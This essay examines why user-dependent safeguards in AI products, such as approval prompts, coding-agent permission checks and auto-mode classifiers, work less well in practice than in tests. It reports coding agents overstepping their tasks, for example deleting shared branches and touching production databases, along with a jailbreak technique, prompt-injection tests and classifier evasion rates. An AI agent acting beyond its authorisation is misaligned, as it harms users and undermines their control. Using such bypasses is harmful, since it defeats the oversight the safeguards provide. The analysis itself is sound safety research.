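# Safeguards in AI products that users can override, bypass or avoid

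## How a safeguard comes to depend on its users

A safeguard is a technical measure built into a product to prevent harm to the user or other people. Consumer AI products contain many of them. Chatbots refuse some requests, assistants ask for confirmation before they send an email, and partly automated cars check that the driver is watching the road. Some safeguards work whatever the user does, but many work only if users leave them on, pay attention to them, and don't switch to a product without them. Engineers can test how well a safeguard works, but it often prevents less harm in use than the test results imply, because people react to it.

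ChatGPT's approval card is an example of a safeguard that depends on its users. A user can connect ChatGPT to an email account or a file store and have it act there. Before acting, ChatGPT may show a card that describes the app and the proposed action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists Deny, Allow once and Always allow among the possible buttons. Someone who reads the card and notices that an email has the wrong recipient can stop it, but someone who presses Allow once without reading is only briefly delayed. If the user presses Always allow, the card stops appearing for the actions that the permission covers.

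People understandably stop reading confirmation requests that they always approve. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user describes keeping a project backlog in Notion, a planning program, with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT asked for confirmation every time it updated a page's properties. The user approved every time, found the work "unnecessarily slow", and asked for a way to allow such edits permanently while keeping confirmation for destructive ones. This is one person's complaint, but it seems fair, because a request that is always approved takes time and prevents very little. Other companies offer users much the same choice. In Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the options for the company's Work assistant include Continue, which covers one action, and Always allow, which covers a function for the rest of the session.

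### Terms

The *default* is the setting that applies when the user does nothing. For ChatGPT's connected apps, the default is a permission called "Allow low-risk actions", unless another setting takes precedence. With this permission, ChatGPT carries out low-risk actions without asking, and may ask about riskier ones or decline them.

A *lock* is a setting that the person it restricts cannot change. For example, employees who use ChatGPT in a company-managed workspace do not get "Always allow" as a lasting permission for these approvals. The same setting may not be a lock for an administrator, who can often change what an employee can't.

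Users *override* a safeguard when they switch it off or overrule it through an option the product offers, such as "Always allow". They *bypass* it when they get round it in a way the maker did not intend. *Jailbreaking* is the form of bypass specific to AI models, in which a user words a request so that a model gives what its maker trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel.

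*Substitution* means switching to another product, account or tool because of a safeguard. For example, an employee who dislikes their company's restrictions might connect their work account to a personal ChatGPT account. OpenAI lets Enterprise customers block new connections of this kind for supported apps, which suggests that some employers worry about them.

*Friction* is effort, delay or interruption before an action. The approval card is one example, but a maker can also add friction to the override itself. OpenAI warns that its broadest permission, Allow all actions, carries elevated risk, and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu. A user who wants it may have to look in the settings of a single app or connected account.

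*Habituation* is responding less and less to a warning or prompt because it keeps appearing. When the response is a click on "approve", this is usually called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) uses the term for users of its coding agent who stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Risk compensation* is taking less care because a safeguard makes people feel safer. For example, a user might give an assistant vaguer instructions because they expect a prompt to appear before anything goes wrong. *Uptake* is the share of eligible people who switch on an optional safeguard. If 1,000 parents could turn on a parental control and 80 do, uptake is 8%.

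A person who meets a safeguard can therefore keep it, override it, bypass it, or use something else instead of the product. Some of these responses are easier for the maker to observe than others. An override passes through the product's own settings, so the company can count it and perhaps redesign the prompt that led to it. A successful bypass may look like ordinary use. Substitution is even harder to observe, because the original maker sees at most a drop in someone's activity, and any resulting harm occurs on another company's product. A company that studies only its own logs will tend to undercount bypasses and substitutions.

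### Active and passive protection

Public health researchers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. The distinction they use owes much to William Haddon Jr., whom *An Injury Prevention Perspective on the Childhood Obesity Epidemic* (Pollack, 2009) names as one of the founders of injury epidemiology, the study of how injuries arise across populations. Haddon treated most injuries as the result of harmful amounts of energy reaching the body, and looked for every point at which something could interrupt the transfer. A safer driver could do this, but so could a guardrail, a padded dashboard, or a signpost that gives way when a car hits it.

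Among these options, Haddon preferred measures that require no action from the person at risk. In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, Baker and Haddon (1974) defined passive protection as measures that "do not require individual cooperation in order to be effective". Active protection requires the person to act each time. As an example, they compared purifying a city's public water supply with telling every household to boil its own water. In cars, airbags are passive because they inflate by themselves in a crash, while seat belts are active because somebody has to fasten them on every trip.

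The case for passive protection rested partly on how badly the alternatives had done. Baker and Haddon described a careful trial of television messages about seat belts in a community with two separate cable networks, only one of which carried the messages. The films were professionally made and viewers saw them many times, but belt use did not rise. A national version would have cost about seven million dollars. Carmakers had also fitted 1972 models with a buzzer and light to remind people to buckle up. These had no substantial effect on belt use, and most people found ways to circumvent them. (The stricter starter interlock of 1974, which tied starting the car to the belts, did raise belt use at first.)

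Active measures also do the most for people who are sober, attentive and well informed at the moment it matters, and these are often not the people in most danger. Baker and Haddon pointed out that airbags and guardrails save lives in crashes caused by drunk or inexperienced drivers, so safety planners do not have to eliminate drunkenness before they can prevent deaths. *Environmental measures to improve pedestrian safety in low- and middle-income countries* (Sabi Boun, Janvier and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about changes to roads and streets, which act on everyone regardless of age, health, literacy or behavior.

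*A Framework for Public Health Action* (Frieden, 2010) extended the reasoning from injuries to health in general and arranged public health measures in a pyramid of five tiers. Social and economic conditions such as poverty form the base. Above them come changes to the setting in which people live, then protections that people need only once or rarely, such as vaccination, then continuing medical care, and at the top education and counseling. Measures lower down tend to reach more people and to need less effort from each person. Near the top, at least a third of patients do not take their medicines as advised, and firm personal advice to stop smoking doubles the rate of quitting but does not work for 90% of the smokers who want to quit. Fluoride in the public water supply, a second-tier measure, reaches even people who never think about their teeth. Frieden's test for measures in this tier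 is that people would have to make a significant effort *not* to benefit.

That test is useful for software too, because it draws attention to how easily people can avoid a safeguard. Avoiding a city's water supply is harder than opening a different chatbot in another browser tab, so a safeguard that needs no action from the user can still fail to protect people who switch to another product.

*Passive vs. Active = Life vs. Death*, a 1975 paper on crash protection, strongly supported the general preference for passive approaches, crediting them with great and lasting effects throughout the history of public health and active ones with far lower returns. This is a historical generalization rather than a controlled comparison, and it comes from a paper that also criticized carmakers for choosing active measures. Engineers may have found passive solutions mainly for the hazards that were easiest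 to engineer away. Frieden's pyramid is likewise a framework with examples, and Frieden allowed that education is the only measure available for some problems.

The label "passive" can mislead, so it is better to look at what a safeguard requires of the person it protects. Sabi Boun and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of street design and classed all such measures as passive. Slowing the traffic worked best; in two South African districts, speed humps were associated with a 23% fall in the number of pedestrians hit by vehicles. Footbridges, underpasses and marked crossings often did little, and sometimes the risk went up. In Cape Town, people kept crossing the road near footbridges, partly for convenience and partly because they feared crime on the bridges. A footbridge protects only people who walk to it and climb the stairs every time they cross, while a speed hump slows drivers without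 the pedestrian having to do anything.

Passive measures have drawbacks. They take away choices, which is one reason why fluoridation and smoke-free laws have caused so much dispute, while school lessons against smoking stay popular despite consistent evidence that they do little or nothing. Passive measures can also be slow to spread. Baker and Haddon expected many years to pass before most cars on the road had airbags, even if every new car got them. They preferred passive protection "whenever feasible", but for AI assistants it sometimes isn't, because often only the user knows whether an action is the right one. A filter can stop an assistant from emailing a password to a stranger, but it can't easily determine which of two colleagues named Anna the user had in mind.

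Many products combine the two. In November 2026 OpenAI launched a digital wallet that lets its personal agents, called Dots, shop for their users. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or Face ID, which is active protection. The wallet also charges the card through a payment token in place of the card number, which protects even a buyer who reads nothing. OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time. Users would then act occasionally instead of on every purchase, a bit like getting a vaccination in Frieden's scheme. But nobody would review individual purchases before payment, so a great deal would depend on how tightly people set the limits.

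### Counting what is left

Some simple bookkeeping helps in comparing cases. The formula below is only that, and does not come from the public health literature. Take the harm that would occur without the safeguard as 1. The share that remains after people have reacted is

Remaining harm = k(1 − e) + b + s·m

where

- k is the share of people who keep the safeguard,
- b is the share who defeat it, by override or bypass,
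- s is the share who leave for another product, so that k + b + s = 1,
- e is the safeguard's efficacy, the fraction of harm it prevents among people who keep it,
- m is the risk of the product people move to, relative to the original product without the safeguard.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of users keep a safeguard, 20% defeat it and 10% leave for another product (k = 0.7, b = 0.2, s = 0.1). In tests the safeguard prevents 80% of the harm (e = 0.8), and the other product is 1.5 times as risky as the original without its safeguard (m = 1.5). If total harm without the safeguard is 1, the users who keep it contribute 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, those who defeat it contribute 0.2, and those who leave contribute 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. The total is 0.49, so the safeguard cuts harm by 51%, compared with 80% in tests.

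Because the three shares add up to 1, the reduction in harm simplifies to k·e − s(m − 1). In the example, this is 0.56 − 0.05 = 0.51, or 51%. A safeguard that never failed (e = 1) would raise the reduction only to 65%. Halving the safeguard's failure rate from 20% to 10% would raise the reduction to 58%, and persuading half of those who defeat the safeguard to keep it would raise it slightly more, to 59%.

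A stricter safeguard can also reduce harm less than a weaker one. Suppose that a new version scores 95% in tests but annoys people enough that only half keep it, 20% defeat it and 30% leave. Harm then falls by about 33%, compared with 51% for the weaker version. If s(m − 1) is larger than k·e, the safeguard increases total harm. But m can be below 1 if people move to something safer, and it is zero for those who give up the activity.

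The formula has no separate variable for some of the behavior described earlier. A user who approves every card without reading it still counts as a keeper, because they haven't switched anything off, but their behavior makes e lower than it was in tests. Risk compensation also lowers e. For an optional safeguard, k cannot exceed uptake, and people who never switch it on belong in b because their risk doesn't change. The formula also leaves out convenience, so the time the Notion user lost has to be counted separately.

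The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that all three groups start with equal risk, which they probably often don't. If the 20% who defeat the safeguard in the first example were three times as likely to come to harm as everyone else, the reduction would be about 36% instead of 51%. But that 20% might be mostly experienced users who know when a warning is a false alarm. If they had a third of the usual risk, the reduction would be about 59%.

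## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and also acts on a computer. A developer gives it a task such as fixing a failing test, and the agent searches the project's files, edits them, runs programs, reads the results and tries again, sometimes for hours. Much of this happens on the command line, a text interface where one short line can install a program or delete a folder. Examples of coding agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

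Agents sometimes do damage while trying to help. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared repository. In another, it tried to change the structure of a production database (one that a live service depends on).

Until August 2026, Claude Code's main safeguard was to ask the user first. In the setting that Anthropic now calls Manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, shows the user what it is about to do, and waits. This active protection is tedious. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* conceded that the prompts prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and one complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click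 something".

### Overriding the prompts

Claude Code gives users several ways to override the prompts. An *allow-rule* is a line in a settings file that lets matching commands run without asking. A narrow rule might cover only the command that runs a project's tests. A broad one might cover every command that starts with "python", and because a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet, that rule permits almost anything. Users can also pick "don't ask again" in the prompt itself, which stops further prompts for commands of that kind. The most drastic option is bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts and checks at once. (Despite the name, choosing it is an override.)

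Users have to enable bypass mode when they start a session. The first time they do, Anthropic shows a warning and asks them to accept responsibility for what happens. Once they accept, they don't see the warning again. A few actions, such as deleting the user's entire home folder, still trigger a prompt in this mode. Users can turn off these prompts too, through a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions".

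Many people use these options. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules of the "python" type, which permit almost anything. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written rules, so the share of users with such broad rules could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly half. About 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

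Other companies have published less data. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex users can likewise approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. In its internal traffic, OpenAI found "a sizable minority" of users who allow every command beginning with "python". So the habit isn't unique to Claude Code, though Anthropic is the company that has measured it.

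*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever that script contains. These reports can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to harm, because users who weren't harmed had nothing to report.

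### How closely people read

Users who keep the prompts approve nearly all of them. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in its earlier engineering post and 97% in August 2026. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a careful reader would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic agrees that most are probably routine. The company also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they are evidently willing to push back. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as preferring a different design, so the gap is weak evidence about how many dangerous commands users approve.

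Surveys suggest that people often approve requests without paying much attention, though the answers are self-reported. After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about approving seven types of agent action. It found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed the code that agents wrote were hardly more careful about approving actions. Of this group, 61% often approved at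 least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and click through more prompts. The correlation doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, but it gives little reason to expect that telling developers about the danger would fix the problem. Television messages about seat belts similarly failed to get people to wear them.

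The most direct evidence is an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, an automated check, on the same commands.

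The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89%. Anthropic published the totals and the two counts of cases where the tester and the check disagreed. The remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

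In this experiment, testers mostly failed to catch what the check missed. They blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 5%, a smaller share than they blocked overall. Requiring both the check and the tester to approve each command would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with habituation. However, each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't state how the study chose when to make the swap. If the late swaps went mainly to people who had been rushing through the prompts, some of the decline would reflect differences between people rather than repetition.

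With this many testers, chance alone is unlikely to have moved the 13.6% by more than about two points. The study's design is a bigger concern. Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that came out ahead. More importantly, the testers were not working on their own projects, and someone who approves a destructive command in a throwaway environment may be making a reasonable judgment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The 13.6% is therefore not a reliable measure of how often developers protect their own work.

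 The true figure is probably higher.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an independent study, found a much higher figure. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the task called for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. They still missed a lot, but one of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved and many may have welcomed. Without that call, they blocked 68%.

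Yan's participants had an easier task than developers in a coding session. They saw 18 prompts rather than hundreds, each in plain language, and they only had to supervise the assistant, while a developer is also trying to build something. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticizes vendors because users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate, and current designs overlook what users need in order to do this well.

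The two studies give a rough range of 10% to 45% for the share of dangerous commands that the prompts stop. This assumes that all sessions carry equal risk and that the prompts do nothing in the 25% that start in bypass mode. If users in the other sessions catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, the prompts stop about 10% overall (0.75 × 0.136). If they catch 59.6%, the prompts stop about 45%. Broad allow-rules would lower both figures, because they let many commands in those sessions run without a prompt. Long coding sessions are probably nearer the bottom of the range.

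### Handing the decision to an automated check

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a *classifier*, a second AI model that allows or blocks Claude's actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the commands Claude is trying to run. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations from this input so that they can't mislead the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach, so the user often doesn't have to do anything.

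The check can be imperfect and still do better than tired people. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers whose attention declines with each request, and finds that sending them more requests can make the outcome less safe. This result comes from a model rather than a study of real reviewers, but the reasoning is sound if fatigue is roughly as strong as Anthropic's experiment suggests.

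How good the check is depends on both how many dangerous actions it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100% in the experiment with the testers, which didn't report false alarms for either side. The classifier works in two stages, a fast filter that leans toward blocking and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. Anthropic's earlier post reports that, on 10,000 real actions from its staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

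Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes, because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the check would block between four and five harmless actions for every dangerous one it stopped. Each mistaken block does little harm, since Claude just tries something else, but these mistakes make counts of blocked actions hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, would also have about a 10% chance of at least one block.

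In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Independent researchers have focused on this weakness and measured much worse performance than Anthropic did.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on 128 tasks that were deliberately vague about what Claude could touch. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because it allows edits to files inside the project without consulting the classifier. Those edits made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Of the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable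 ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because the workload was so different.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). In a typical task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say that it should delete only the user's own files. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence that stated the limits and reran the checks on the same actions.

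| Product | Misses, vague request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, vague request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 8% | 37% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2% |

When requests were vague, the checks could barely tell good actions from bad, if at all. Codex blocked 7% of the actions that went too far and 10% of those that didn't. The samples are small, especially for Claude Code, whose agent overstepped only 24 times. Its classifier was also inconsistent, missing 10, 13 or 16 of those 24 actions on repeated runs. A stronger model didn't solve the problem for Codex or Qwen Code.

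Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no reviewer could have known about it without further information. The user might have known whose files they meant. Handing the decision to a classifier therefore gives each command a more attentive review, but without the user's knowledge of what they intended. When a command is dangerous on its face, like those in Anthropic's experiment, attention matters most and the classifier does far better. When a command is wrong only because of what the user had in mind, a person who read the prompt could have the advantage. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues measured how people do on these tasks, so it is unclear how often people would keep that advantage over hundreds of prompts.

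Users could supply the missing knowledge once, at the start of a task, instead of at every prompt. When the agents in Yang and colleagues' study repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no actions outside those limits in 384 runs. But the limits came from the study's answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users may leave out a limit that matters, or prefer not to decide in advance. In one group of Yan's study, people set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% of the overreach overall.

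Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

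Anthropic didn't assign the modes at random in this comparison, and people have good reason to choose manual review for their riskiest work. Anthropic recommends it for high-stakes changes to production systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each step by hand whenever a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if both safeguards work equally well. The percentages also depend on what else the safety systems flagged. The result is consistent with the experiment, but it adds less evidence than its size suggests.

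Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The company made 720 attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent, Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode off, so most of the protection comes from the models rather than the check. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher later got past auto mode in three or four out of five attempts, on small samples.

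The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement. Willison also notes that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. This view seems about right, because there is strong evidence that people read prompts badly, but the evidence on how well the check performs depends heavily on who chose the test.

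### The change of default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and those using cloud providers had to opt in at first. In current versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

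The new default mainly affects people who had never chosen a mode, and people tend to keep defaults. Users who had set a different default kept it, though Claude Code may show them a one-time prompt offering to switch. They include people who had made bypass mode their default, so the change doesn't automatically apply to the users with the least protection. Anthropic's usage figures predate the change, and it would be useful to know what share of sessions still start in bypass mode.

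In auto mode, Anthropic suspends allow-rules that would let almost any command run, such as those covering everything that starts with "python", because those commands would otherwise never reach the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for running tests, stay in force. The broad rules return when the user leaves auto mode. This design is sensible because it removes the effect of an old override without requiring the user to find and delete it.

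If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return. Users can't change these thresholds. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the blocked action. These rarer prompts may get more attention than the old ones did, but users may still approve flagged actions. In another group in Yan's study, a model screened the assistant's actions and referred the doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven that went beyond the task, and users approved 46% of them.

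Users can still switch a session from auto mode to Manual mode with a keyboard shortcut, or make Manual mode the default in settings. Bypass mode also remains available. Within auto mode, a user can often clear a block by telling Claude that the action is allowed, but has to name the specifics, such as which branch Claude may overwrite. This doesn't work for a few kinds of action, including sending secrets outside the organization, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Users can also tighten the check, for example by telling Claude not to publish any code until they have reviewed it. The classifier treats this as a reason to block, but the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written deny-rule for any restriction that must hold.

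Company administrators can disable auto mode, bypass mode or both for everyone in the organization. Disabling only auto mode could lead employees who are tired of prompts to use bypass mode instead. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward skipping the checks entirely.

The gain in convenience is large. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic found that, at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it complete about 25% more pull requests. This comparison isn't randomized either, and people who delegate more work to Claude may be more likely to choose auto mode and already more productive. More pull requests also mean more code to review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers already agreed that line-by-line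 review couldn't keep up with what agents write.

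## Security warnings and break reminders

Web browsers interrupted people with security warnings long before Claude Code had permission prompts. Browser makers have recorded millions of reactions to these warnings and have sometimes randomly assigned users different versions, so the results are good evidence about which kinds of friction change behavior.

A browser shows a full-page warning when it suspects that opening a page is dangerous. Malware and phishing warnings appear when a site is on a list of sites that spread harmful software or impersonate other sites to steal passwords. Certificate warnings appear when the browser can't verify that it has reached the right site. A certificate is a digital document that confirms a site's identity, and an invalid one may mean somebody on the network is intercepting the connection. More often, the site's owner has set something up badly or forgotten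 to renew the certificate. The user can usually go back or click through to the page. Clicking through is an override because the warning itself offers the option.

### How often people click through

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during ordinary browsing. It measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people overrode.

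| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded five of the six warnings most of the time. Laboratory studies had suggested that people would override warnings much more often. In two of them, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox certificate warning, compared with 33% of people who saw a similar warning in ordinary use. More than 40% of participants in one study said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers may have approved dangerous commands for the same reasons.

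Chrome's certificate warning was the exception, likely partly because it raised so many false alarms. Most certificate errors probably had harmless causes, whereas the list behind the malware and phishing warnings had a negligible rate of false alarms. The warnings also looked different, and Google spent the next few years testing how much their design mattered.

### Wording, layout and extra steps

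In August 2013, Google randomly assigned some Chrome users to see one of seven certificate warnings. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, by Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, reports the results for 130,754 warnings. A copy of Firefox's warning lowered Chrome's click-through rate from 67.9% to 56.1%. Adding a picture barely changed the rate, which was 68.9% with a policeman who stared at the user and 66.5% with a criminal.

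The copied warning took two clicks to override, because users had to press "I Understand the Risks" before the button to proceed appeared. Of those who made the first click, 98% made the second. Firefox's own warning had a further step, a dialog with technical details about the error, and about 15% of the people who reached it turned back. In the earlier data, Chrome's malware warnings took two clicks to override and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users overrode theirs more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when they see a warning, and that more clicks rarely change it.

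New wording did little better than the pictures. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tried to write a certificate warning that people would understand. Chrome's old text warned that the site's certificate came from an issuer the operating system didn't trust. The new text warned that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit card details. This lowered the reading level from about 11th grade to between 6th and 7th.

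In a randomized test on pre-release versions of Chrome, the new wording in the old layout only reduced the click-through rate from 69.1% to 67.9%. The new wording and a new layout together reduced it to 41.7%. The new layout made the safe choice a bright blue button and moved the option to proceed behind a link labeled "Advanced". After Google released this version to everyone in 2014, the rate fell from 63% to 38%. It was still 39% several months later, so novelty alone doesn't explain the drop.

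Most people who turned back probably didn't understand why they should. Felt and colleagues asked survey respondents what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking their email, and offered two answers, malware on their computer or a hacker reading their email. The hacker was the correct answer, and 49% chose it with the new text, compared with 38% with the old. Even 49% is no better than guessing. The layout therefore protected people without requiring them to understand the threat, which is useful when a warning is right but gives them little help in recognizing a false alarm.

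The redesign also added a click. This is compatible with the finding that extra clicks do little, because the 98% figure covers only people who had already made the first click. Hiding the option to proceed can also affect people who never look for it, or who take its absence as advice not to proceed. Google changed the button and hid the link at the same time, so the test can't separate their effects. Some users may have thought they couldn't proceed and opened the page in another browser. The researchers couldn't count these users, though they monitored Chrome's help center and saw no complaints from people who couldn't find the link.

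Research on email also suggests that longer explanations add little. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants received simulated phishing emails, some with a warning on top. Participants clicked links 3,964 times in the group without warnings, 1,427 times in the group with short warnings, and 1,289 times in the group with detailed ones. The warnings greatly reduced clicks without taking over the whole screen, but a warning that doesn't fill the screen isn't always enough. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites an experiment in which 79% of participants heeded a warning that interrupted them, compared with 13% for one displayed alongside the content.

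### False alarms

False alarms are common enough to waste a lot of users' time. According to *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, a study of more than 300 million Chrome errors, harmless conditions trigger hundreds of millions of browser warnings a month. Chrome users decided how to respond to half of certificate warnings within 2.1 seconds. At two seconds each, every 100 million warnings take up about 56,000 hours. This estimate doesn't account for the effect on people who give up on a safe site.

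People may also learn from false alarms to ignore real ones. In the 2013 data, Chrome users overrode warnings about untrusted issuers, the most common certificate error, 81.8% of the time, and warnings about expired certificates, which were rarer, 57.4% of the time. About half of the clicks through untrusted-issuer warnings came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see these differences as a sign of habituation, but they also raise another explanation, that an expired certificate surprises people because the site worked the last time they visited.

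Chrome made things worse by repeating warnings that users had already overridden. It remembered an override only until the user closed the browser, so someone who regularly visited a badly configured site could see the same warning every day. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned users to versions of Chrome that remembered overrides for different lengths of time, and analyzed 1.6 million warnings. They also measured how often people turned back from a warning they had previously overridden.

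| How long Chrome remembers an override | Click-through rate | Rate of changed minds |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser closes | 44% | 16% |
| One day | 37% | 16% |
| One week | 30% | 21% |
| Three months | 25% | 26% |

Google chose to remember a user's override for one week. A longer period would have interrupted users less often, but it would also have left them exposed to an attacker for longer after a mistaken override. After the one-week policy launched in September 2015, the click-through rate in general use was 28%.

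Much of this large apparent gain in attention could come from removing repeated warnings from the count. Suppose Chrome shows 100 warnings under the old policy, and people turn back from 56 and override 44. If 19 of those 44 are repeats that the new policy would suppress, people turn back from 56 of the remaining 81 warnings, or 69%. That accounts for almost all of the measured improvement without any change in behavior. The experiment shows that Chrome can drop many repeated warnings with only modest downsides, which is worthwhile in itself, but it doesn't establish that people pay more attention to the warnings that remain.

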